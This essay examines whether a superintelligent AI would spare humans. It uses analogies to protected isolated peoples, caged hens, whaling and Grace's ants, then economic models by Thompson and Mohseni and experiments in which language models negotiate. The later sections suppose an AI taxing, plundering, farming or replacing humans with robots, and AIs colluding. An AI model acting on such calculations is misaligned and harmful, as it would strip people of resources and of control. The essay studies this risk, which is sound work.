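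In India, *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956* protects the Sentinelese, the only inhabitants of North Sentinel Island. Vajiram & Ravi, a civil service exam coaching company, says the reserve covers the island and the sea within 5 kilometers of it. Outlook Business' *American Arrested for Trespassing on North Sentinel Island* puts the limit at five nautical miles, or about 9 kilometers. A notice to tour operators in Andaman Sheekha lists a maximum penalty of three years in prison and a fine of 10,000 rupees, a little over $100, for breaking the regulation.

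India adopted this policy gradually. Between the 1960s and the late 1990s, officials occasionally visited with coconuts and other gifts. In 1974 they left a doll and a live pig on the beach. The Sentinelese speared both and shot a filmmaker in the thigh with an arrow. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who landed after they had warned him off. The Sentinelese could not keep out the Indian navy, but their arrows give a lone trespasser good reason to stay away, so they have a little more leverage than Hume's powerless creatures.

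### What the two states give up

North Sentinel covers about 60 square kilometers, according to Wikipedia's *North Sentinel Island*. A 5-kilometer belt around it covers about 220 square kilometers of sea. India gives up one part in 55,000 of its land and some fishing for perhaps 50 people. India keeps ships and aircraft in the islands for other reasons, so guarding North Sentinel probably adds little to its expenses.

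Brazil sets aside much more. Survival reports that 88 isolated groups live in 75 million hectares of forest with at least partial recognition as Indigenous land, nearly 9 percent of the country. If all of it could earn $50 a hectare annually as cattle pasture, Brazil would be giving up $3.75 billion a year. That is a little under 0.2 percent of its national output, compared with the 0.26 percent of income that rich countries give in foreign aid. The $50 is an illustration, and it leaves out gold, timber and oil, which could be worth far more in particular places. Many other Indigenous people live on this land, so Brazil isn't giving it up for isolated groups alone.

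Guarding the forest costs far less than the land could earn. Brasil 247 (2026) reports that marking the boundary of the Kawahiva do Rio Pardo territory will cost 5.5 million reais, or about $1 million. A budget document from the Câmara dos Deputados shows proposed funding for a broader Indigenous rights program falling from 69.2 million reais for 2025 to 54.5 million for 2026, and warns that this endangers the protection of isolated peoples. The 2026 figure is less than 0.0005% of Brazil's national output. Brazil is thus saving money on the least expensive part of the policy, much as aid donors did when they cut malaria prevention.

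### Nickel and a port

The Indian government treats another isolated people, the Shompen, very differently. It plans an industrial port and other large developments on their home island, Great Nicobar, in the same island chain, though most Shompen reject contact with outsiders. Great Nicobar lies near one of the world's busiest shipping routes, while North Sentinel has little that anyone wants. Survival fears that the project could annihilate the Shompen. The organization has an interest in emphasizing the danger, but settlers' diseases have already killed large numbers in some Shompen groups.

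On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, about 500 isolated Hongana Manyawa live above valuable nickel deposits. Survival International says that mining companies knew about these people for at least a dozen years and mined there anyway. A major partner withdrew after a public campaign, but mining continues. Carmakers use nickel in electric-car batteries, so new technology has increased what other people would give up by leaving the forest alone. A reserve on land that seems worthless may therefore be lost once someone finds a use for the land.

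### Kawahiva and Ituna-Itatá

Valuable resources do not always decide the outcome. *Povos indígenas isolados ante as políticas da extrema direita brasileira no governo* (Aparicio, Girardi and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite data to compare forest clearing inside territories where isolated peoples live with clearing within 40 kilometers of their borders. The totals below sum its yearly figures for 2014 to 2023.

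| Territory | Legal protection | Cleared inside (hectares) | Share of territory | Cleared nearby (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawahiva do Rio Pardo | Permanent possession declared in 2016 | 21 | 0.005% | 124,000 |
| Vale do Javari | Permanent | 1,200 | 0.01% | 22,000 |
| Uru-Eu-Wau-Wau | Permanent | 4,400 | 0.2% | 142,000 |
| Piripkura | Temporary orders since 2008 | 2,700 | 1% | 87,000 |
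| Ituna-Itatá | Temporary orders since 2011 | 23,900 | 17% | 88,000 |

People cleared a great deal of land around Kawahiva, so a lack of demand can't explain why its forest survived. Legal status seems to have mattered. Someone who clears forest protected only by a temporary order can hope that the government will let the order lapse and recognize the new claim. Ituna-Itatá also lies near the Belo Monte dam, which brought people and roads to the region, so its weaker protection was not the only difference.

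The clearing in Ituna-Itatá looks more like land speculation than efficient farming. In 2023 officials removed just over 5,000 cattle, about one for every five hectares cleared, whereas Brazilian ranches typically keep around one per hectare. At roughly $600 a head, the herd was worth about $3 million, so the invaders cleared a sixth of the territory for a very small addition to Brazil's wealth.

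Kawahiva gives some reason for hope. By 2026 it had gone four years without detected deforestation. Aparicio and colleagues put its isolated population at about 30, but *Unpublished images of isolated indigenous people* reports that Funai believes the group is growing and now has 40 to 50 members.

### Policing one's own side

Brazil can afford to give up the gold in a reserve, but a poor miner may be unwilling to. Suppose he could earn $10,000 from a season of illegal mining, but would earn nothing and lose $20,000 in equipment if officials caught him. He does better to stay out only if the chance of getting caught is more than one in three. If a rise in the gold price doubles his earnings, that chance has to be more than one in two. National growth makes the gold a smaller part of the country's wealth but does not reduce the miner's temptation. As with the squatters on Native American land,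 a government that wants to keep its promise has to restrain its own citizens.

That work can be dangerous. In the Vale do Javari, near the border with Peru, illegal gold dredges are most common where the largest number of isolated groups live. The government removed Bruno Pereira as Funai's head of isolated peoples in 2019, after he led an operation against the miners. Criminals murdered the Funai agent Maxciel Pereira that year, and Bruno Pereira and the British journalist Dom Phillips in 2022.

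But Brazil's government did not always protect the reserves. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, from 2019 to 2022, Funai's budget fell by as much as 40 percent and officials let some temporary orders lapse. Funai gave confidential files on Ituna-Itatá to the invaders' lawyer and to a senator who wanted the land opened. The files included the locations of traces of isolated people. In 2021 a Funai team confirmed that an isolated group lived near the Mamoriá river, but the agency's leaders refused to recognize the group.

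Clearing in the eight areas that Aparicio and colleagues studied rose from 6,433 hectares in 2015–2018 to 26,244 in 2019–2022. Ituna-Itatá accounted for 78 percent of the later total. After the government changed, clearing fell to 1,001 hectares in 2023, so policing seems to reduce clearing when a government wants it to.

### New laws in Brazil and a refusal in Peru

Brazil's Congress has been weakening Indigenous land rights even under a more sympathetic president. *Entre avanços e riscos*, by the Indigenous lawyer Maurício Terena (2026), describes a long dispute over whether a people can claim only land it physically occupied on October 5, 1988, the date of Brazil's constitution. Such a rule would penalize groups that settlers had already driven out. The Supreme Court rejected it in 2023, and Congress then put it into law. In December 2025 the court rejected it again, but allowed the government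 to offer other land in some cases where the government says it cannot restore the original territory. That month the Senate approved a constitutional amendment to bring the rule back.

A 2025 law on environmental permits also requires review of a project's effects on Indigenous lands only if those lands have completed the recognition process. Funai estimates that this leaves out 297 territories, more than 40 percent of those it recognizes. The estimate covers all Indigenous lands, including many with no isolated peoples. Terena is not a neutral source, since he used to direct legal work for Brazil's main Indigenous federation, but the figure comes from Funai, a government agency.

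The Mashco Piro of Peru number about 750 and are thought to be the largest isolated people in the world, according to *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people's territory* (Heath, 2026). In 2024, dozens of them appeared on a riverbank a few miles from logging concessions. In late October 2026, a government commission refused to enlarge their 829,941-hectare reserve, according to *Perú* (Sierra Praeli, 2026). It also rejected a study that would have recognized isolated peoples in the proposed Atacuari reserve. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has an open case against Peru over its treatment of the peoples in the existing reserve.

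Farther north, Indigenous organizations want to protect a 16-million-hectare corridor along the border with Brazil. The corridor contains more isolated groups than anywhere else on Earth. Down To Earth's *Largest population of isolated communities in the Amazon under imminent threat* (2026) lists oil and gas exploration, mining, logging and new highways among the pressures on it.

### Harm that nobody intends

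Even well-meaning visitors can kill isolated people, who have little or no immunity to common diseases. Survival says disease typically kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. In 1880 a British expedition kidnapped several Sentinelese and took them to Port Blair, where they fell ill and some died. During the Covid pandemic, Funai suspended permits to enter Indigenous lands but did not remove the loggers and miners already there. Brazil's Supreme Court had to order the government to set up health barriers.

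Pollution can also cross a boundary that outsiders respect. Gold miners use mercury, which flows downstream and builds up in fish, so a mine outside a reserve can poison people inside it.

In November 2026 a group of isolated Awá approached a village in Araribóia, a territory in northeastern Brazil that they share with the Guajajara people. They accepted food and went back into the forest. Rao (2026), in *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, thinks the destruction of their habitat was the likely reason they came. That is plausible but not certain. Satellite data show little clearing inside Araribóia, but they count only land stripped of trees. Illegal loggers can take the valuable trees and scare off game while leaving most of the forest standing. People also cleared some 92,000 hectares around the territory between 2014 and 2023. The Guajajara run patrols against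 loggers, and several of the guards have died in the conflict.

Governments can prevent some of this harm by vaccinating field staff, keeping medical teams ready and creating buffer zones around reserves. Distance also helps, because an island is easier to seal off than a forest surrounded by farms. The Sentinelese, who live on an island, appear healthy to observers offshore. Humans sharing Earth with an AI's industry would have less protection than island or forest peoples, because the industry's waste heat would warm the whole planet even if the AI never entered the places where people lived.

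## Caged hens, whales and ants

Humans are further ahead of other animals than any human group has ever been ahead of another. A hen can't bargain, sue or fight back, so how well she lives depends almost entirely on how much people care and how much they would have to pay to treat her better, which is known to within a few cents.

### A penny or two an egg

Farmers who use conventional cages may give each hen as little as 67 square inches, less than a letter-size sheet of paper. Cage-free hens usually live in crowded barns, but they can walk around, spread their wings and lay in nests. The Humane League, a charity that campaigns against cages, puts the extra production cost of cage-free eggs at 19 cents a dozen, or 1.6 cents an egg. The trade publication Agriculture Dive estimates it at 8 to 19 percent. The European Commission's *Market Situation for Eggs* (2026) shows barn eggs selling for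 11 percent more than cage eggs at packing stations, or about 1.7 euro cents more for a 60-gram egg. Free-range eggs sold for about 4.5 euro cents more than cage eggs.

At 19 cents per dozen eggs, moving all the remaining caged hens in the United States into barns would cost about $760 million a year. A study summarized in FMI's *Executive Summary of Challenges Associated with the Transition to Cage Free Eggs* estimates that wholesale buyers would have to spend at least $21.6 million more a year for each 1 percent cut in conventional egg production to keep producers from losing money. At that rate, eliminating cages would cost about $2.2 billion a year. Both figures are less than 0.01 percent of US GDP.

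These pennies would buy hens a less miserable life, but not accommodation. Farmers kill cage-free hens too when they start laying fewer eggs, and in most countries hatcheries kill male chicks soon after they hatch.

### How many hens are still caged

USDA (2026) estimated that the United States had 148.8 million cage-free hens in mid-2026. USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) puts the total number of hens laying eggs for people to eat at 312 million, so 52 percent were in cages. The world figure in the table is an estimate for commercial flocks from Compassion in World Farming's *Review of Global Egg Production 2023* (2023), and the European figures come from the European Commission.

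| Place | Year | Share of hens in cages |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2023 estimate | 84% |
| United States | 2026 | 52% |
| European Union | 2025 | 36% |
| Poland | 2025 | 62% |
| France | 2024 | 31% |
| Germany | 2025 | 0.7% |
| Austria | 2025 | 0% |

The share of the world's hens kept in cages has probably not changed much in a long time. The Poultry Site's *IEC Report* (2010) estimated that about 85 percent of the world's eggs came from conventional cages in 2010, though that figure counts eggs instead of hens and comes from a survey of 35 countries. Sustainable Food Business' *Open Wing Alliance cage free egg 2025 report* gives a more recent count of more than four billion caged hens.

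National wealth explains these differences poorly. France is much richer than Slovenia but keeps twice the share of its hens in cages, and nearly all hens in Japan live in cages.

### Voters, companies and shoppers

In the United States the cage-free share was less than 5 percent in 2010, according to United Egg Producers' *Facts & Stats*, and is now about 48 percent. A government study described in Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production* attributes the increase to state laws and company policies. Californians voted in 2008 to outlaw the standard cages on farms in their state. Several states later banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, which also affects farmers elsewhere who want to sell there. According to the study's forecast, these bans would cover nearly a quarter of Americans by 2026.

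Campaigners also pressed companies for cage-free pledges. PoultryMed's *OWA cage-free egg fulfillment report 2025* says companies worldwide had kept 92 percent of the pledges due by 2024, as counted by the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal advocacy groups. The count excludes pledges with later deadlines, including those of Walmart and Kroger, which backed out of promises to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, according to Agriculture Dive.

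Shoppers would probably not have done this by themselves. According to a Humane League press release, *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026), 85 percent of American adults find it unacceptable to confine hens in cages. But WATTAgNet's *Cage free shift study proves many consumers are indifferent* reports that 55 percent of shoppers choose eggs mainly on price. An American eats about as many eggs in a year as one hen lays, so a shopper who pays extra gets roughly one hen out of a cage. A voter who supports a ban may help free millions, and everyone else has to pay too. Hen welfare is therefore a good example of what Forethought calls a moral public good, which many people want but few will pay for alone.

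Some of this progress is fragile. In October 2026 a federal judge dismissed the Trump administration's suit against Michigan's cage-free rules (CBS News, *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production*, 2026). Less than a month later a state judge struck down Arizona's cage-free rule, rejecting the agriculture department's claim that it had broad authority to make such a rule (Fischer, *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*, 2026).

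The European Union banned conventional cages in 2012 but still allows "enriched" ones, which have a nest, a perch and a little more space. Compassion in World Farming's *Laying hens business case for a cage free transition 2024* (2024) lists several countries that went further, including Austria, which banned enriched cages in 2020. After a citizens' petition, the Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose an EU-wide ban. It missed that deadline, and a proposal on hens was due by the end of 2026, according to Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026).

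Animal Policy International also found that EU egg imports rose from about €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025, and that around nine in ten imported eggs came from caged hens. So a rich country can ban a cruel practice at home and keep buying the product from abroad. Imports have undone little of the progress so far, because they come from about nine million caged hens, while farmers in the EU still cage 143 million.

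### Richer people eat more eggs and meat

People who grow richer can more easily afford to treat animals well, but they also want more animal products. World meat production has grown about fivefold since 1961, while the population has grown less than threefold. Compassion in World Farming reports that egg consumption per person rose 14 percent in a decade, and that the world had 7.9 billion laying hens in 2020. PoultryMed's *Global Egg Market Forecast to Expand* puts yearly consumption at fewer than 50 eggs per person in parts of Africa and more than 300 in Japan and Mexico. Mexico is far poorer than Japan, so income isn't the only influence, but very poor people can't buy many eggs.

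Suppose people in a poor country each eat 50 eggs a year, all from caged hens. They grow rich, start eating 300, and move half their hens out of cages. They now have three times as many caged hens per person as before. To get back to the original number, they would have to move five-sixths of their hens out of cages. The real increase may be larger, because many hens in poor countries live in backyards rather than cages.

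As people have grown richer, they have wanted more eggs from hens. The argument from growth assumes instead that the strong want a fixed amount from the weak, which shrinks as a share of the strong's wealth. If an AI wanted something that harmed humans to supply, it too might want more as it grew richer.

### Whaling until it stopped paying

Blue and fin whales used to be fairly safe from people because they could outswim rowing boats and sank when killed. In the 1860s the Norwegian Svend Foyn began hunting them from steamships with cannon-fired exploding harpoons. From 1925, factory ships with a ramp at the stern let crews process whales far out at sea. Robert Rocha, Phillip Clapham and Yulia Ivashchenko calculate that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, about 700,000 of them in the 1960s. As people grew more powerful, they gained more substitutes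 for whale products, which made it easier to leave whales alone, but they also became much better at killing them.

Whaling countries did try to limit the catch. In 1946 they signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), partly to preserve whales for the industry's future. For years the IWC set a single Antarctic quota for all fleets, so each fleet raced to kill as many whales as it could before the season's quota ran out. The quota was measured in "blue whale units", with one blue whale counting as much as two fin whales or six sei whales. The Soviet Union also killed about 180,000 whales that it never reported.

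Even a single owner of all the whales might have wiped them out. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that killing off a species can be the most profitable choice if its population grows more slowly than invested money. Suppose an owner has 1,000 whales worth $10,000 each, and their number grows by 5 percent a year. Killing only the yearly increase brings in $500,000 a year indefinitely. Killing them all at once brings in $10 million, which earns $800,000 a year at 8 percent interest.

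The example leaves out the expense of hunting, which rises as whales become scarce and may save the last few. But this did little to protect blue whales in the Antarctic, because crews hunting the more numerous fin whales could also shoot any blue whale they came across. The IWC banned blue whale hunting only in the mid-1960s, when very few were left.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend all commercial whaling, starting with the 1985–86 season. By then the yearly catch had fallen by more than three-quarters from its peak. Vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in margarine and soap, and Britain and the Netherlands had given up Antarctic whaling nearly twenty years earlier. The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. All seven opponents had whaling industries, while most of the countries in favor had little or nothing to lose.

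Public concern also played a part. Recordings of humpback songs sold widely in the 1970s, and Greenpeace began confronting whaling ships in 1975. Countries without whaling fleets joined the IWC and helped form the three-quarters majority needed for a moratorium. A United Nations conference had called for a moratorium in 1972, when whaling was more profitable, but the IWC rejected the proposal.

Scarcity and cheap substitutes therefore seem to have ended most whaling, and concern for whales then kept it from returning. Japan objected to the moratorium but gave way after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters, so the whales benefited from American leverage. Japan left the IWC in 2019 to resume commercial whaling, and Norway has hunted commercially since 1993, but the two countries together have recently killed fewer than 1,000 whales a year. Few people now want whale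 meat or oil, so it is hard to know whether concern for whales would survive strong demand.

Whale populations have recovered unevenly. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell to about 450 in the 1950s and had reached about 25,000 by 2019, close to their number before whaling. Antarctic blue whales fell from roughly 239,000 to a few hundred, and surveys in the late 1990s found about 2,300. The North Atlantic right whale still numbers only about 380, although governments have protected it since the 1930s. Ships and fishing gear keep killing right whales accidentally.

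### Katja Grace's ants

*We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), an essay by the AI researcher Katja Grace, starts from the point that humans took whale oil by force, but many services can't be taken that way. Its title is a common reply to people who hope that a powerful AI would trade with humans. The implication is that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything we would pay for, and that we would be in the same position with the AI.

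Grace argues that ants could do a lot for us, such as cleaning pipes, carrying glue into cracks, looking for smoke inside walls or chasing other insects off crops. They could also leave our houses, which would save us the trouble of killing them. Overpowering them wouldn't get us any of these services, only their dirt and a few crumbs.

She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost $3 if they accepted sugar. She allows $5 to tempt them away from gathering their own food. Meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs, so a colony could keep the floor clean for $5 a day. A human cleaner charging $35 an hour would have to finish in under nine minutes to match that, and cleaning floors is one of the jobs where ants have the smallest advantage.

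Grace concludes that the obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People have no way to explain a job to ants or promise to pay for it, and ants may not have the memory to keep their side of a bargain. AIs and humans can already communicate, so the comparison with ants fails. They wouldn't need to share every concept to trade, since "go over there and we won't kill you" would be enough for a useful deal.

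The partnership between people and greater honeyguides, a wild bird, supports her view. In parts of Africa, the birds lead people to bees' nests. The people open the nests and take the honey, and the birds eat the wax. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in Mozambique that hunters who used a traditional call had a 54 percent chance of being led to a nest, compared with 17 percent when the researchers played other sounds. Humans are far more capable than honeyguides, but the two can signal to each other and both gain by it. The partnership has declined where people have started keeping bees or buying sugar.

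### An AI could build a better worker

That decline points to the main objection to Grace's argument. Ants would be valuable to us because we can't build machines that do what ants do. A superintelligence probably could build machines that do what humans do, from the materials and energy that humans use. Cattle are safe from replacement for now because nobody can yet turn their feed into better beef without them, but herds may shrink if cultured meat succeeds, just as the number of horses fell after the tractor.

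Grace accepts that AIs may eventually do everything humans can, and that humans would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She even wonders whether an AI would keep trading with ants after it had stopped trading with people. But she doubts that humans would lose all their uses at the moment AIs became powerful, so trade might still protect people for a time. That seems plausible, though a bargain made during that time would face the commitment problem once humans were no longer useful.

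Humans could still offer one service, staying out of the way, but an AI would have to keep paying for it indefinitely. If a household could keep ants out with 10 cents' worth of honey a day, or get rid of them for good with $10 worth of poison, the poison would be cheaper after 100 days. Better technology might lower the price of honey as well as poison, so extermination need not become relatively cheaper. A patient AI would not mind a short delay, but it would give full weight to later payments, so the more patient it was, the worse it would find a deal that required payments for as long as humans existed.

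In *Max H's Shortform*, Max H replies to Grace that current AIs are themselves more like the ants. People can pay OpenAI for access to ChatGPT, but they can't pay the model to try harder in a way that it understands and enforces. Language models communicate extremely well, so this is a problem for Grace's diagnosis. To trade, a party must also be able to keep what it earns and refuse a bad offer.

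### Harm from being useful

Grace's own figures show why the ability to refuse matters. Ants that could find food elsewhere would need $5 a day, but ants with no other source of food would work for $3. Anyone who could both talk to ants and fence them in would save $2 a day by fencing them in. Human slaves could talk to their owners, who used this to give them orders.

Hens are very useful but have no leverage, since they can't withhold their eggs and don't lay fewer when farmers cage them. In *Egg producer attitudes and expectations regarding the transition to cage-free production*, a survey of American producers, the producers expected an average of 295 eggs a year from a caged hen and 284 from a cage-free one. A farmer who thinks only about profit therefore has a reason to choose the worse treatment.

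Chickens are extraordinarily numerous because people find them useful. If only survival mattered, they would be among the most successful birds in history. But their wild ancestors, the junglefowl of South and Southeast Asia, roam forests and lay perhaps a dozen eggs a year. By that standard, a caged hen would probably have been better off if people had never found a use for chickens. Some people reply that she would then not have existed, but that is a poor defense of a life so bad that she might be better off without it.

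Being ignored is not safe either. According to a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo, livestock make up about 60 percent of the mass of all mammals, humans 36 percent and wild mammals 4 percent. People wanted land and didn't set out to harm most of the wild species they displaced. Still, wild animals whose habitat survives usually live much as their ancestors did, unlike farm animals.

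The better-worker objection is a reason to think humans are less likely to end up like hens. An AI that could build something more useful than a human would have no reason to keep humans for their labor. Humans are more likely to be farmed if the AI wants something that only they can supply, such as human approval, and doesn't care how it gets it.

### Favored species and the makers of AI

Concern for animals has sometimes been enough to protect them when that took little sacrifice, but it has usually come late and favored some species over others. Whales are huge and intelligent, and they sing. Most countries stopped whaling once they had little reason to continue. Hens got help more slowly, although helping them would cost only pennies an egg. People catch roughly a trillion wild fish a year, and few countries regulate how those fish die.

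One objection to the comparison is that animals had no part in making humans, whereas humans are building AIs, training them on human text and trying to give them particular values. An AI might therefore care about humans in a way that humans have never cared about hens, and it would almost certainly know what humans want.

Knowledge alone has not helped hens much, though. In the survey of egg producers, 45 percent rated cage-free housing best for animal welfare, more than chose conventional cages, yet most of the country's hens were in cages. Humans, unlike hens, have a chance to shape what the stronger party values, but they have to use it before that party is strong enough to resist correction.

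## Two models of trade between humans and a stronger AI

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that a superintelligence with no concern for humans might spare them because it would want what they go on to produce. It would often tax them instead of taking everything at once. Mohseni thinks this protection would not last, because an AI that could do without humans would lose its reason to leave them what they need.

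Thompson and Mohseni also use different standards. Thompson asks whether humans would escape catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they would be at least as well off as before AI. An AI that took 40 percent of what people produced each year would meet Thompson's standard but could easily fail Mohseni's.

### Sanctions and rivals

Thompson's AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that humans own, which it can buy or steal. In his first case, humans are still strong enough to take back stolen zinc and punish the thief, for instance by cutting its electricity. The AI will buy the zinc if it expects them to retaliate. Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to its owners. If recovering it and punishing the AI would cost them 4, the threat to retaliate is credible. If it would cost them 15, they are better off accepting the loss, and an AI that knows this will steal.

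In the second case the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighboring territories and people can move. An AI that takes everything gains a lot once, then loses many of its producers to a less greedy neighbor. It may therefore prefer to skim, taking only as much as it can without driving people away. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". People never return to ordinary trade, because the AI always gains more by skimming than by paying.

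This protection requires a neighbor that wants more people and would treat them better than a plunderer would. It also requires that the AIs not collude, as Thompson acknowledges.

### A monopolist's choice

In Thompson's third case, people have nowhere to go. He borrows from the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a bandit who settles in a territory to rule it has a stake in its prosperity that a passing bandit lacks.

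Let *S* be what the AI gets by stealing everything this year, and *T* what it could take every year as a tax that leaves people enough reason to keep producing. After a theft people produce much less, so the AI can take only *s* in each later year. Let *δ* be the AI's discount factor, meaning the value it places today on a unit it will receive next year. Taxing forever is worth

*T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *δ*),

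and stealing is worth

*S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*).

The AI prefers to tax, or is indifferent, if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, trading is worth at least as much to the AI as stealing when its discount factor is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At two-thirds, both are worth 120. With these payoffs, only a very impatient AI would steal, since an AI that discounts the future by 3 percent a year has a discount factor of about 0.97.

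Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a way to make them less likely to seek power. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have more reason to plunder than a patient one.

An AI that taxes people might limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax schedule, if people then produced enough extra to make up for what it could no longer seize. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient owner would feed, heal and educate slaves if that increased their output over time, so a self-interested owner would avoid gratuitous cruelty. But the owner would have no selfish reason to avoid cruelty that was profitable, as keeping hens in cages is for farmers.

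### Payment in advance

Thompson's last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from a group of people, perhaps because many other AIs are after the same zinc, and so has no future income to protect. He adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI pays first.

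Suppose the zinc would be worth 10 to the AI on delivery, and the AI could gain 8 by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay people in advance if it values a later delivery at least 80 percent as much as an immediate one. Otherwise it will leave them alone, living at subsistence.

Thompson calls this his bleakest scenario, but when the AI does pay, he gives humans the same payoff as in ordinary trade, which is better than being taxed. That seems too favorable to humans, because his game ends once people deliver the zinc, so the AI can't take its payment back. The AI also can't force people to work the way slave owners did.

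He concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

### Replacing the taxpayers

These results also depend on humans producing something that the AI couldn't get with fewer resources on its own. In a footnote, Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, arguing that the AI would have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc. But the AI might build simple mining robots and give them the land, energy and equipment that people had been using.

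In the tax example, stealing leaves the AI with only 10 a year because the people it robbed have little reason to produce. If the AI could instead clear those people off the land and earn *r* a year from robots, after paying for the robots' upkeep, *r* would replace *s* in Thompson's condition.

| Yearly yield from robots (*r*) | Discount factor needed for the AI to keep taxing people |
|---|---|
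| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | None is high enough |

The AI's patience protects people only while they yield more than the robots would. Once the robots yield more than 40, a patient AI has a stronger reason to replace people than an impatient one, because it puts more weight on future income. A sufficiently patient AI would accept any one-time expense of clearing the land and building the robots in return for a permanent gain.

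Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He says it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them through side effects such as pollution, which they could pay it to stop. It is unclear what they could pay with. Such an AI might also want the land under the mine, even if it had no use for the miners.

### Mohseni's condition for a bargain

In Mohseni's model, the AI's need for humans can vary. Humans get a share *x* of one unit of resources, and the AI gets the rest. The AI's capability, *κ*, is how much of its goal it could achieve with all the resources and full human cooperation. Its independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its productivity it would keep without humans, so at *θ* = 1 it doesn't need them. To get human cooperation, the AI must leave humans at least enough to sustain their labor and institutions.

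An AI with no concern for humans achieves *κ*(1 − *x*) with their cooperation and *κθ* if it takes everything and works alone. It does better by cooperating only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. Its capability, *κ*, multiplies both amounts, so it doesn't affect which option is better.

Under Mohseni's Proposition 1, some division leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other if and only if 1 − *θ* is greater than both the share humans need to reach their baseline and the share that keeps them working. Suppose humans need 10 percent to reach their baseline and less than that to keep working. A deal is possible if the AI's independence, *θ*, is 0.8, because human cooperation is then worth 20 percent of its output, but not if *θ* is 0.95, because cooperation is then worth only 5 percent.

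The second part of the proposition adds *γ*, the loss humans could inflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's full output. The share humans need must now be less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*. At an independence of 0.95, humans who could destroy 6 percent of the AI's potential output might still get their 10 percent. At full independence, they would need to be able to destroy more than 10 percent. The AI would then be sparing them to avoid that damage, and would be better off if they didn't exist.

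Humans can reach their baseline through exchange only if their cooperation is worth more than the share they need, and comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee that. Competition between AIs doesn't remove this limit. Rival AIs might bid against one another for human help, as in Thompson's second case, but none would bid more than 1 − *θ*.

Even when some deal could benefit both sides, they may reach a different one. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would pay people just enough to keep them working or what they could get by refusing, whichever was more. This is much like Thompson's tax. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions and found that a deal good for both sides was possible in 62 percent, but that bargaining with an unconcerned AI produced one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and aren't probabilities.

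Some humans may also keep their leverage much longer than others. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, it can play them off against one another until none gets more than its disagreement point. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 percent controls something the AI can't do without, such as computer chips. The elite stays above its baseline until independence reaches 0.92, even if the AI has no concern for it. The other 95 percent already depend heavily on the AI's concern when independence is 0.5, partly because Mohseni assumes they bargain from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict.

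### Bargaining between unequal AIs

Researchers have begun having language models bargain with each other to test whether the more capable negotiator gets the better deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

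For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran a more controlled test. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. They ran 480 negotiations between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini, and compared them with negotiations between two copies of each model.

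| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |

The stronger model took more in both roles. As a seller, it made an average profit of $931, compared with $680 for the weaker one. But the losses from delay mattered more than ability. The researchers told the agents how much value each side would lose with every round. In these pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 67 percent when delay hurt the seller more to about 26 percent when it hurt the buyer more. Ability also predicted little when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google.

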